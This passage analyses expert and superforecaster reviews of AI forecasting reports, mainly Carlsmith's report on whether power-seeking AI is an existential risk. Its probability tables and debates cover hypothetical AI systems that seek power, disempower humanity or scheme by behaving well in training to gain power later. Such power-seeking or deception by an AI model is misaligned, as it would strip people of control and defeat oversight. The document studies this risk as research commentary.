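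He built an alternative model in which changes in growth persist. He divided history into periods in which output grew by a fixed factor, and listed the multipliers by which the growth rate changed from each period to the next. To simulate the future, he picked multipliers at random from this list. If growth is 3% and the first multiplier is 1.5, growth rises to 4.5%. If the next is 0.5, growth falls to 2.25%, and later changes start from there. Each multiplier picked is also added to the list again, so a run of slow periods makes further slow periods more likely.

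This moved the median date of explosive growth from 2043 to 2093 and left about a 15% chance that it would never happen. Davidson then ran both models on shorter histories.

| Data begin in | Median date, Roodman's model | Median date, Davidson's alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 2043 | 2093 |
| 1 CE | 2051 | 2092 |
| 1000 | 2091 | 2082 |
| 1300 | 2098 | 2089 |
| 1600 | 2171 | 2117 |
| 1800 | 2213 | 2302 |

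Roodman's early date depends on very old data, which are little more than rough estimates. Davidson added that Roodman's model fits badly when the data start in 1300 or later, so the dates it predicts from those data could easily change by several decades.

Davidson's own model is also sensitive to his choices of how much output grows in each period and how heavily to discount older changes. Other choices give median dates from 2071 to 3756, although he distrusted the settings behind the latest dates. With period lengths he trusted, the median still ranges from 2071 to 2274. In one table, he labels these as dates of a "singularity", when output becomes infinite, although elsewhere he gives 2093 as the median date of explosive growth.

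Roodman's paper includes the data series, so others can try their own models on it. Davidson's list of sources includes his own online notebook, which runs code in a browser. As a colleague, Davidson had easier access to Roodman than an outsider would, but he was not gentle in criticizing the model. Open Philanthropy published the criticism within about a year of the paper's release, much sooner than Roodman's comments on biological anchors. Roodman reviewed drafts of Davidson's report in depth, but the appendix has no review by him, so readers can't tell whether he accepted the criticism of his model.

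### What forum readers made of the reviews

One of the most informed comments on the Effective Altruism Forum came from someone who had written a master's thesis on the historical feedback between population and ideas. The commenter had replaced the usual population estimates with radiocarbon data and found no clear acceleration in growth until the past few hundred years, only a few jumps and long periods of stagnation. The commenter had not read Davidson's report and warned that the thesis was rushed. The thesis was connected to a project by Garfinkel, who had already reviewed a draft of the report and made similar criticisms of the ancient data.

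Readers later disagreed about how much weight to give the economists' doubts. In a discussion of the probabilities used by the Future Fund, another grantmaker concerned with AI, one user quoted critical passages from the reviews of Davidson's two reports as evidence that those probabilities were too high. A second user found the passages weak, arguing that the reviewers of the priors report criticised its precision without giving different answers, that Jones appealed to intuition and admitted he might be wrong, and that Vollrath acknowledged that AI might create new products that people want. A third user repeated this reply and called the reviews weak evidence.

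The second user was right about the priors report, where Halpern had said Davidson's estimate was as reasonable as any other. The description of the growth reviews is less fair. Jones gave detailed arguments as well as intuitions, and Vollrath did give a different answer, practically zero compared with Davidson's 60%. But Vollrath had conceded points to Davidson that weakened his case for such an extreme number, and a reader could find these concessions only by following the whole exchange.

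After Open Philanthropy changed its name, a forum user reposted the full exchange between Jones and Davidson and offered to bet up to $10,000 against short AI timelines.

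## Reviewers' probabilities for the 2021 report on power-seeking AI

Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI needed reviewers from more than one profession, because its argument runs from forecasts of AI progress, to how people design and deploy AI systems, to how the world would respond if some of those systems went wrong. Open Philanthropy sent the report to philosophers, AI researchers and forecasters, and asked each of them for a probability for every step. Readers could compare the reviewers' probabilities with Carlsmith's in a table. Ben Jones had declined to give a probability when he reviewed Davidson's growth report, so readers of that review had to guess how much he and Davidson disagreed.

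Carlsmith made the draft public in April 2021. On 16 December he posted ten reviews, many with his replies, under the title *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021). In June 2022 he put a formatted version of the report on arXiv, an archive where researchers post papers without peer review. He added a review by Eli Lifland in October 2022, one by Ben Levinstein in July 2023, and a summary of superforecasters' answers in October 2023.

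### Six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) worries about AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. Their plans also reflect a fairly accurate understanding of what they could achieve by gaining power over people. He calls these "APS" systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. Power is useful for almost any objective, so he expects such systems to have a reason to seek it by default, an idea known as instrumental convergence. If their objectives are faulty, they may seek power in ways that nobody intended.

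Each probability in his argument assumes that all the earlier premises are true.

| Premise | What has to happen by 2070 | Carlsmith's probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty | Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
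| High-impact failures | Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 14% |
| Disempowerment | This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The 65% for timelines is Carlsmith's own forecast, which draws on Open Philanthropy's other investigations, including Cotra's and Davidson's. He would have added a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit all six premises. He asked readers to hold the numbers "very lightly", since his central estimate moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. The result was about 40% with his highest inputs.

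In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. He had split the argument into premises so that people could see where they disagreed, but he left the six original probabilities in place and did not say which had changed. Readers can't work this out from the new total. Raising both of his 40% premises to 56% would double the original estimate, but so would many other combinations.

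### The questionnaire and the people who answered it

The questionnaire, *Alignment report reviewer questions*, was much like the one Halpern had answered, but added a request for a rough probability for each premise. The instructions defined these probabilities through bets. For example, someone who thinks it less than 10% likely that Kanye West will be the next president would rather win $10,000 if a ten-sided die lands on 1 than if West is elected. Reviewers sent their answers to a colleague of Carlsmith's, who would pass them on unless a reviewer wanted to keep something private, much as journal referees can send an editor remarks that the author won't see.

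Four of the reviewers were academic philosophers: Levinstein at the University of Illinois, Christian Tarsney and David Thorstad at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, and David Wallace, a philosopher of physics at the University of Pittsburgh. Nate Soares ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies how to keep very capable AI under control. Ben Garfinkel studied AI governance at Oxford, and Neel Nanda worked on AI safety. Lifland, like Kokotajlo, was a forecaster, and Leopold Aschenbrenner had studied economics. One anonymous reviewer was a software engineer on an AI research team, and the other was an academic computer scientist.

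At least half of the named reviewers worked, or had worked, for organisations that Open Philanthropy funded. The organisations include MIRI, the Global Priorities Institute, Garfinkel's institute at Oxford, and Ought, where Lifland had been an engineer. Carlsmith also thanked Soares and Garfinkel for input on earlier stages of the project, and Wallace had commented on a draft of Carlsmith's brain report. These ties don't seem to have biased the reviewers towards any one answer, because the highest and lowest estimates both came from people at funded organisations.

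An academic economist who works on AI also reviewed the report but declined to have the review published in this form.

### Twelve sets of probabilities

Carlsmith collected the answers in a spreadsheet. The table lists them from the highest overall probability to the lowest, with his own for comparison.

| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall, by 2070 |
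|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | 85% | – | 95% | – | – | 95% | Over 77% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| *Carlsmith* | *65%* | *80%* | *40%* | *65%* | *40%* | *95%* | *5%* |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
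| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | – | 2% |
| Anonymous 1 (engineer) | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Anonymous 2 (academic) | Over 99% | 50% | – | Over 80% | Far below 1% | Far below 0.1% | Below 0.001% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

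Soares used a shorter version of the argument, so his last figure covers every premise after alignment difficulty. Kokotajlo's six answers multiply to 44%, well below the 65% he gave overall. Reviewers did not have to calculate the overall figure from the premises, and some, including Kokotajlo, worried that doing so gives too low an answer.

The estimates range from 1 in 5 million to more than 3 in 4. The median of the twelve is 2.75%, about half of Carlsmith's figure. The mean is about 17%, most of which comes from the estimates by Soares, Kokotajlo and Lifland. Someone deciding how much to spend on AI risk could reach quite different conclusions depending on which average they used.

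The two lowest totals depend on a few extreme answers. Thorstad gave 1 in 1,000 for alignment difficulty and 1 in 200 for disempowerment. With Carlsmith's figures for those two premises and his own for the rest, his total would have been about 0.7%, some 32,000 times higher. The anonymous academic's total is low because of the last two premises, but according to notes in the spreadsheet, this reviewer may have misread the catastrophe premise, and "over 99%" for timelines might have meant over 0.99%.

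No single premise explains the spread among the other reviewers. Lifland gave the same probabilities as Carlsmith for timelines and catastrophe, and his other four are at most twice Carlsmith's, but the differences compound into a total six times higher. Garfinkel's probabilities multiply to about one hundredth of Kokotajlo's, and the largest contribution to that gap is a factor of five on alignment difficulty.

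Wallace and the anonymous engineer both arrived at 2%, for nearly opposite reasons. Wallace thought APS systems were unlikely by 2070, but that trillion-dollar failures were almost certain if people built the systems and aligning them was difficult. The engineer thought the systems would almost certainly be possible, but expected early accidents and the reactions to them to prevent failures on that scale. Wallace's total would have been about 11% if he had accepted Carlsmith's 65% for timelines. The engineer's would have been about 15% with a 65% probability of high-impact failures. Evidence that APS systems were coming soon would therefore raise Wallace's estimate much more than the engineer's.

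From the written comments alone, a reader would probably have thought that Garfinkel's and Soares's estimates were close to Carlsmith's. Garfinkel found the report "very reasonable and balanced" and described himself as somewhat more "optimistic" than Carlsmith, but his estimate was about a thirteenth of Carlsmith's. Soares called it "clear, extensive, and well-reasoned" and agreed with its conclusion that the risk was at least 5%, but his own figure was about fifteen times that.

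The reviewers were not all estimating exactly the same thing, so someone who read only their numbers could also misinterpret them. Garfinkel was unsure which outcomes counted as permanent disempowerment, and asked about a world described by Robin Hanson in which software copies of human minds run the economy. Carlsmith replied that it would depend on whether the copies counted as human and on how far people had intended the change, and he accepted that some versions were an edge case for his definitions. Soares used his own concept of a dangerous AI system instead of Carlsmith's APS systems. One forum reader asked Carlsmith to show the questions next to the answers, since the table's headings did not show that "timelines" meant 2070.

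### Whether people could regain control

Aschenbrenner (2021), in his answers to *Alignment report reviewer questions*, objected mainly to the disempowerment premise. He thought society already consists of badly behaved agents who keep each other in check. He saw China as a misaligned agent with the brainpower of 1.4 billion people and the world's second largest military, and Amazon as another powerful agent with its own aims, but thought competition and law constrained both. In his view, a power-seeking AI system would similarly face rival systems, narrow AI built for cyber defence, and governments that could cut off its computing power. He suggested that the US Navy could stop chip shipments.

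Carlsmith answered that his argument does not require one AI system to defeat everyone else. No single human rules the world, and humans constantly hold each other in check, but chimpanzees are still powerless compared with humans as a whole. He imagined a future with many powerful AI systems, each trying to maximise the clicks on a different website. They might keep each other in check indefinitely while people had no say in what happened.

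He then distinguished two ways people might stay competitive. They might learn to build aligned systems as capable as the misaligned ones, which he thought would solve the problem but might be too hard. Or they might rely on other advantages, such as narrow AI tools, control of computing power and existing armies. He saw these as a temporary fix at best, because the misaligned systems would keep improving. He guessed that he and Aschenbrenner disagreed mostly about how much such advantages were worth.

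Aschenbrenner wrote that he disagreed mainly about correcting failures and about whether losing power would be a catastrophe. On the second point, he thought uncorrected AI systems would probably have values only subtly different from human ones, and might even have better ones. His overall probability was a tenth of Carlsmith's, but the largest part of that difference came from timelines, where his figure was lower by a factor of 2.6. His figures for disempowerment and catastrophe were lower by factors of 2 and 1.9, and both reviewer and author gave the same figures for the other three premises.

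### The objection to multiplying premises

Soares thought that Carlsmith had organised the argument the wrong way round. In Carlsmith's version, there are six premises, and humanity avoids catastrophe if any one of them is false. Soares believed that there were many routes to catastrophe and that humanity had to avoid all of them to survive.

This is related to what Yudkowsky calls the "multiple stage fallacy", in which someone makes an event look unlikely by dividing it into many steps and multiplying their probabilities. One cause is that people are reluctant to give very high probabilities. Someone who never gives a premise more than 90% can't get an overall probability above 53% from six premises, however strong the evidence, but could get 73% from three.

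Another cause is failing to fully assume the earlier premises are true when judging the later ones. Suppose the last three premises before catastrophe all depend on whether governments and companies are competent. Each premise has a 10% chance if they are and a 90% chance if they are not, and the two cases are equally likely. Judged separately, each premise has a probability of 50%, and the product is 12.5%. But if one premise has come true, governments and companies are probably incompetent, which makes the next premise more likely. The correct probabilities are therefore 50%, 82% and 89%, and their product is 36.5%. Multiplication is valid as long as each probability assumes the earlier premises are true.

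Carlsmith had discussed these problems in the report. He had also conceded that the conclusion could be true even if some of the premises were false, which makes his estimate a lower bound. He replied that using fewer premises has its own risk, because it can hide how many things must happen. In an appendix, he restated the argument with three premises, to which he gave probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. These multiply to about 4.6%. The result is only weak evidence that the number of premises made no difference, because he had tried to make all his probabilities consistent. He acknowledged that the exercise did little to remove bias, especially because he was used to thinking in six steps.

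Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, used this short version and put the three premises at 85%, 95% and 95%. Even this seemed a bit low to him, partly because he expected some catastrophes to fall outside the premises. Carlsmith asked for examples, and suggested that people might deploy a dangerous system by accident, or build one out of scientific curiosity without a strong incentive. Soares was mostly thinking of accidental deployment, and of surprises in general that would violate some clause in Carlsmith's conditions.

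These scenarios can't explain much of the gap between 5% and 77%. Carlsmith told a forum reader that he didn't think they made up more than about half of the risk, and even if they made up half, including them would only double his 5%. His and Soares's probabilities for the same three premises still differed by factors of 1.3, 2.7 and almost 5. The two men therefore disagreed mainly about AI, although the objection to multiplying premises is a sound warning about method.

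Soares expected a system with sufficiently good reasoning to be able to kill everyone, for example by designing microscopic machines that spread unnoticed. He also expected this ability to arrive suddenly, because a design that is 90% right does not do 90% of the job. Carlsmith compared this with aeroplanes, which at first flew only a few hundred feet and improved over decades. Soares replied that a nearly finished design might do impressive things but would not be enough to save the world. Carlsmith was more persuaded by another of Soares's examples, that trained software engineers can achieve things in 100,000 hours that six-year-olds cannot achieve in a million.

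Soares gave much better odds if AGI arrived after 2070, and most of his hope for survival by that date came from the possibility that AI would take longer than he expected. He and Wallace agreed that the date mattered a great deal, although their estimates of overall risk were among the furthest apart.

Some forum readers defended the method. One wrote that good forecasters often divide a question into steps because people tend to overestimate the chance of something dramatic happening, though this reader had never used more than four steps. Another agreed that such chains give answers that are too low when one cause affects every step, as when capable people are all working towards the same goal. This reader suggested estimating how hard and how well people were trying, instead of treating each success as an independent chance event.

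### Avoiding catastrophe or reaching safety

Lifland made a related complaint about the question itself. He thought that asking how a catastrophe might happen leads people to imagine one dangerous AI system and consider whether someone would stop it. He wanted Carlsmith to ask how likely the world was to reach a position where nobody would deploy an AI system that could disempower humanity. He compared this to the "win conditions" that players think about in strategy board games, which are positions from which they can be fairly confident of winning.

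The chance of catastrophe and the chance of avoiding it add up to 100%, so in principle it shouldn't matter which one reviewers are asked to estimate. Lifland argued that people answer the two questions differently, particularly when many groups can build the technology. If ten companies each have an independent 20% chance of deploying a dangerous system, the chance that at least one does is 89%, but a reviewer who pictures one company will think the danger is modest. In such a world, a probability above 90% for a premise could be quite reasonable, though it would feel overconfident.

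Carlsmith replied that the probability of a good future was too broad a subject, because it would include people misusing well-behaved AI systems, merely mediocre futures, and disasters unrelated to AI. He agreed that it was important to reach a state where nobody deploys dangerous systems, and that the report could perhaps say so more clearly. Lifland answered that a state can be stable enough to prevent catastrophe without being close to ideal, so his question need not be as broad as Carlsmith feared.

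Lifland seems right about this, and Carlsmith's appendix does not address it. The appendix includes "positive" versions of the argument, in which humanity is fine, but Carlsmith produced them by denying each premise in turn. He doesn't describe a lasting state of safety in them or estimate how people would get there. Lifland's probabilities for the original premises multiply to 30%, and he put the chance of any existential catastrophe involving AI at about 35 to 40%.

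### Thorstad and the missing case for power-seeking

Thorstad complained that Carlsmith had not given enough reason to believe the argument. He wanted more of a positive case for instrumental convergence, and more clarity about what sort of planning and how much strategic awareness the systems would need. He also doubted that any loss of human power would be permanent. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad later criticised mathematical attempts to prove that AI agents would tend to seek power.

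Other reviewers shared some of these doubts. Garfinkel otherwise admired the report, but found instrumental convergence its least convincing part. He thought it misleading to talk about giving an AI system "the right objectives", and he expected networks of specialised systems to do much of the work of science and industry, in which case there might be no single system seeking power. Carlsmith said he was unsure how much this mattered, and compared the problem to predicting Google's behaviour by treating the company as a very large human. He agreed there was more reason for optimism if power-seeking came only from interactions among many systems.

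Carlsmith later wrote that general arguments about AI risk rarely cover how an AI system's motives are structured, or the trade-offs it would face in deciding whether to seek power, and he called his 2021 report "somewhat guilty in this respect". He said he had tried to do better in his report on scheming, where an AI system behaves well in training in order to gain power afterwards.

Thorstad's criticism is more convincing than his probabilities. The lack of an argument for a premise is a reason not to accept it with confidence, but giving it a probability of 0.1% means being 99.9% confident that it is false, which also requires an argument. One such argument is that most detailed stories about the future turn out to be wrong. Carlsmith shared this concern, and wrote that his whole picture seemed like "a very specific way things could go". But he had allowed for it in his estimate, at least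 roughly, and the alignment premise only compares the difficulty of two kinds of engineering. It is difficult to see how general doubt about predictions could lower that premise's probability to 1 in 1,000.

### What Carlsmith changed

Open Philanthropy told reviewers it wanted their comments so it could improve the next version. The June 2022 version has the same six premises and six probabilities as Carlsmith's public draft. Its only obvious substantive change is the May 2022 note about his higher estimate, which he also added to the draft. He does not credit the reviews for that change or list any edits he made because of them.

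After a forum reader objected that 5% implied too much confidence in a good outcome, Carlsmith said he might make the range of his estimates more prominent in the main text. The 2022 version still gives the range in a footnote. Lifland's suggestion came four months after that version and Levinstein's review came a year after, so neither could have influenced it.

Carlsmith mostly treated the reviews as a record of disagreement. He replied to objections in the reviewers' own documents, often at length, but did not change the report's argument. Someone who reads only the report will see his side and the one-line note, but will not learn that Aschenbrenner and Garfinkel thought the risk was below 1%.

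He also revised his estimate in the opposite direction from most of the reviews. The ten reviews he posted in December 2021 had a median estimate of 2%, and five months later he raised his own from 5% to more than 10%. He may have found the high estimates better argued, or he may have changed his mind because of AI progress during that year.

### Twelve chosen reviewers

The median of 2.75% is not a reliable measure of what experts think, because Open Philanthropy chose the reviewers rather than drawing them at random from any group. They also agreed to read a long report on a subject that many academics would have declined to consider. Carlsmith warned of a similar problem with the people he talked to most about AI risk, who were friends and colleagues "heavily selected" for being worried about it. Selection among the reviewers could have made the median either higher or lower.

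With so few reviewers, a slightly different list would have given a different median. Lifland's review left the median at 2%, and adding Levinstein's raised it to 2.75%. Four more reviewers who agreed with Soares would have raised it to 10.5%, while four who agreed with Thorstad would have lowered it to 1.25%. The economist's unpublished review matters less, because the median of all thirteen would be between 2% and 3.5% whatever probability it contained.

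It is also unclear which experts a proper survey should include. One forum reader believed that more than 80% of AI safety researchers at five leading organisations would put the risk above 10%, and thought it odd that Carlsmith's estimate was lower than the specialists'. Carlsmith doubted the figure and did not think these researchers had the kind of authority on AI risk that climate scientists have on the climate. People who think AI is dangerous are more likely to take jobs in AI safety, so opinions in the field partly reflect who chose to join it. The philosophers on Carlsmith's list had less of that bias but also less technical knowledge of how AI systems behave.

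## Superforecasters and an essay contest as paid outside criticism

Open Philanthropy had chosen Carlsmith's twelve earlier reviewers itself, and several of them already worked on AI risk. In 2022 and 2023 it also paid for criticism from forecasters with a record of accurate predictions and from entrants in an essay contest open to anyone.

### The Good Judgment contract

The company Good Judgment sells predictions by superforecasters, whom it selected for their accuracy in forecasting tournaments. Open Philanthropy recommended a $231,000 contract with the company to review Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI. The project had begun in 2022 with another funder, the FTX Future Fund, and Open Philanthropy took it over after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed.

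Twenty-one superforecasters wrote reviews. Good Judgment classed ten as AI experts and eleven as non-experts. In September 2022 all 21 worked in isolation on nearly the same survey as the earlier reviewers, giving a probability for each of the six premises and for the argument as a whole. Good Judgment then moved the questions to a platform where superforecasters could challenge each other and revise their answers, and where others who had not written reviews could add forecasts. It reopened the questions in May 2023 for a last round and took the median of everyone's latest forecast.

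The survey's one new question was whether multiplying the premises gave a very different answer from estimating the probability of catastrophe directly, and in which direction. The question came from Soares's objection that a chain of premises produces probabilities that are too low.

Good Judgment also asked the superforecasters about AGI itself. Their final median probabilities were 12% for AGI by 2043, 40% by 2070 and 60% by 2100. If AGI exists by 2070, they gave a 6% chance that loss of control over it will cause extinction, or drastically curtail humanity's potential, by 2200.

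### Higher on the early premises, lower on the late ones

Carlsmith published the results in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (October 2023). The table lists them alongside his original figures and the earlier reviewers' medians.

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Earlier reviewers | Superforecasters alone, September 2022 | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
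| Timelines | 65% | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 57.5% | 50% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 50% | 13.5% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 85% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Overall, by 2070 | 5% | 2.75% | 0.3% | 1% |

The earlier reviewers' medians for the premises leave out Soares, who used a shorter version of the argument, but their overall figure includes him.

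By May 2023, the superforecasters thought that people would probably build the AI systems Carlsmith described and find them hard to align, but that the systems would probably not take over. Their medians for his first three premises multiply to 42%, twice his 21%, while their medians for the last three multiply to 0.5%, about a fiftieth of his 25%. The disempowerment premise made the largest difference. If Carlsmith had accepted their 5% for it and kept his other five numbers, his total would have fallen from 5% to 0.6%.

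His post does not summarise the forecasters' reasons, and one reader of the LessWrong copy asked how they had justified their low numbers for failures and disempowerment. Good Judgment published 17 of the 21 individual reviews, along with summaries of the forecasters' comments. The other four forecasters, all AI experts, declined to have their reviews published. Two of them had given overall estimates of 5% and 7.7%, so readers can't see the reasoning behind two of the five clear estimates of 5% or more.

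The individual answers help locate the disagreement. The AI experts' median probability that a permanent loss of human power would be an existential catastrophe was 20%, while the non-experts' was 95%, the same as Carlsmith's. The whole group's median of 76.5% falls between the two. The AI experts also gave high-impact failures a median of only 13.5%, against 40% among the non-experts. The two groups roughly agreed on disempowerment, and their median overall estimates were both below 0.5%. This comparison doesn't support the suspicion that superforecasters gave low numbers because they knew little about AI, though it involves only 21 people.

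The Forecasting Research Institute's separate study, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, found a similar division. People worried about AI were most uncertain about alignment and alignment research. For the sceptics, the most informative questions were about the development of lethal technologies and whether AI systems would demonstrate harmful power-seeking. Such a sceptic could accept that alignment is difficult, as the superforecasters did, and still doubt that misaligned systems could defeat humanity.

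### What the multiplication left out

Most of the superforecasters seem to have calculated their overall probability by multiplying the probabilities of their premises, since the product and the overall answer agree closely. Two AI experts clearly did not. One gave premises that multiply to 0.007% but an overall probability of 5%, about 700 times higher. The other's premises multiply to 0.4%, but the overall answer was 15%, the highest definite figure in the group. For these two, the choice that Soares had complained about mattered far more than any single premise. One non-expert gave an overall answer of 12%, lower than the product of about 16%.

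The May 2023 medians are also inconsistent with each other. As Carlsmith pointed out, multiplying them gives about 0.2% for catastrophe and only 0.5% for permanent disempowerment, but the median overall estimate of catastrophe was 1%. A catastrophe that requires disempowerment can't be more likely than disempowerment. Each forecaster may still have been consistent, because the one in the middle on one question may be far from the middle on another. But the medians can't be treated as one coherent opinion.

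Among the 18 forecasters who gave a single overall number in September 2022, the median was about 0.3%, but the mean was 2.6%, mostly because five of them gave estimates of 5% or more.

Some forecasters gave answers that would not fit in a table. One AI expert made two forecasts for each premise because "strategic awareness", a term that Lifland and Thorstad had also found unclear, could mean two different things. A non-expert put the overall risk at "20% or around 0%". Carlsmith averaged the AI expert's paired forecasts, which had distorted the median. He also replaced several of another non-expert's 0.01% entries with wording such as "Less than .5%" because he thought the text of the review warranted it. He made these changes after discussing them with Good Judgment and disclosed them in a footnote. They look reasonable, but an author would not normally edit reviewers' scores of his own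 report.

The superforecasters' answers to the supplemental questions imply a higher risk than their headline 1%. They gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070 and, if that happened, a 6% chance of catastrophe by 2200. Multiplying these gives 2.4%, not counting worlds where AGI arrives later. The longer period may explain the difference. The Forecasting Research Institute studied people worried about AI risk and people sceptical of it, and found that the two groups disagreed less about the risk over longer horizons.

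Another group of superforecasters took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, they put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 13% in a survey after the tournament, a third of the Good Judgment figure. The Good Judgment group last updated its forecasts in May 2023, and the two questions may not have defined AGI in the same way. Even so, a threefold gap between two groups with the same credentials is a reason not to rely too heavily on either number.

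### Carlsmith's response

Carlsmith moved "somewhat", but not heavily, towards the superforecasters' view. The written arguments he had read so far had not changed his mind much. He was unsure how far to defer to numbers when he didn't find the arguments behind them persuasive, especially on long-range questions. He had also already taken into account that many thoughtful people considered the risk lower than he did.

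He saw a weakness in the first reason. Forecasters may disagree less about which considerations exist than about how much weight each deserves, and weighing them may be what good forecasters do best. If so, their written reviews would look unimpressive even when their numbers were right, and someone who waited to be persuaded by the text would miss most of what the forecasters had to offer.

Carlsmith had a better reason not to defer to the superforecasters on the last premise. Whether it would be a catastrophe for AI systems to take power from humans permanently is largely a question of ethics, and a record of predicting events doesn't qualify forecasters to answer it. The difference on this premise can explain only a small part of the overall disagreement, since Carlsmith's total would still have been about 2% if he had used the superforecasters' 40% for it.

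Carlsmith also acknowledged that if higher numbers from the superforecasters would have raised his estimate, consistency required lower numbers to reduce it. The size of the reduction depends on what he expected beforehand. Suppose someone puts the risk at 10%, is 75% sure that the forecasters will come in lower, and would go up to 14% if they didn't. Weighted by their probabilities, the two possible new estimates must average 10%, so this person should go down to about 8.7% if the numbers are lower. Carlsmith thought he would have predicted lower numbers, which makes a small revision defensible, but he had not written down a forecast before seeing the results.

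### A short record and a distant date

The superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolved within months. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* quotes a finding from the project's tournaments that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than ordinary forecasters looking 100 days ahead. AI Impacts warned that this might not hold for other kinds of question. In May 2023, the end of 2069 was more than 50 times as far away as 300 days, and nobody has a track record of forecasting the loss of human control.

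The case for deferring to superforecasters also depends on whom they outperform. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022), by technicalities, Yagudin and Arb, distinguishes the claims that they beat the public, simple statistical models, and experts. Only the last would justify preferring their forecasts to those of someone who has studied AI risk for years.

Later results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament support the first claim but not the other two. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts both did much better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat two simple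 algorithms, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. These results are a reason to give the superforecasters' low estimates about as much weight as the experts' higher ones, and to treat neither as conclusive.

Carlsmith cited that tournament alongside the Good Judgment project as evidence that superforecasters gave lower numbers even after engaging with the arguments "in some depth". A participant in the tournament objected under the LessWrong copy that most superforecasters there had not engaged in any depth, and that there was hardly any arguing in their subgroup. The complaint applies less to the Good Judgment reviewers, because they had to answer a long survey about one report.

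The results attracted little discussion. David Mathers, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, thought they deserved more because they were a mostly outside check on what the movement's big organisations considered the best use of its money. The forum's automatic summary wrongly reported that the superforecasters had rated alignment difficulty lower than Carlsmith did, and Paul Christiano corrected it three days later.

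### The AI Worldviews Contest

While Good Judgment was still collecting forecasts, Open Philanthropy invited the public to criticize its views in an essay contest. Its employee Jason Schukraft announced the contest in November 2022 in *Pre-Announcing the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, describing it as part of an effort to "continually test our arguments about AI". It replaced a larger contest that the Future Fund had abandoned when FTX collapsed, and people could submit essays they had already started for that one.

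Open Philanthropy's contest rules (2023) required each essay to address either the probability of AGI by 1 January 2043 or the probability that, if AGI were developed by 2070, humanity would suffer an existential catastrophe through loss of control over it. There were two prizes each of $50,000, $37,500 and $25,000, for a total of $225,000.

The judges were Open Philanthropy employees from both its global health and longtermist teams. Open Philanthropy kept their names secret so that entrants couldn't tailor essays to one judge's beliefs, but it published the range of the judges' estimates. They put the probability of AGI by 2043 at 10% to 45%, and of catastrophe given AGI at 5% to 50%. The superforecasters' medians on nearly the same questions were 12% and 6%, near the bottom of each range.

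One panel first removed entries that were not in good faith. The judges then chose at least 24 finalists and six winners from those. They weighted two criteria: whether an essay uncovered considerations that changed a judge's beliefs about AGI's arrival or dangers (67%), and whether it clarified the underlying concepts (33%).

Open Philanthropy received 135 entries to its essay contest. In *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, Schukraft (2023) also announced a separate $75,000 for the Forecasting Research Institute for its write-up of the persuasion tournament, which he called the best recent challenge to Open Philanthropy's view of AI. Open Philanthropy had not funded the tournament, but it had recommended $6.3 million for the institute's later research in December 2022.

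### The argument from interest rates

Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow won a first prize for an essay that used financial markets as evidence about AI timelines. If their argument was right, it counted against both Cotra's dates and Davidson's probability of explosive growth.

The argument relies on a standard result in economics that people have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer soon, or to die soon. If many investors expected either, borrowers would have to offer higher interest rates to attract money. In the simplest model, the real interest rate is r = ρ + θg, where g is the growth rate of consumption, ρ is people's impatience, including any yearly risk of death, and θ is how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. With ρ at 1% and θ at 1, growth of 2% gives an interest rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. A 5% yearly risk of extinction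 would add five percentage points. Long-term rates were far below such levels, so either the markets were badly wrong or transformative AI was not close.

Forum readers criticized the essay on several grounds. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI and had published a rebuttal when the essay first appeared, was confused that the judges rated the essay so highly. Daniel Eth agreed that markets had not priced in AGI, but thought this was obvious without looking at interest rates, because AI shares would have cost far more if they had. Geoffrey Miller doubted that markets that struggled to value cryptocurrencies could price in superintelligence.

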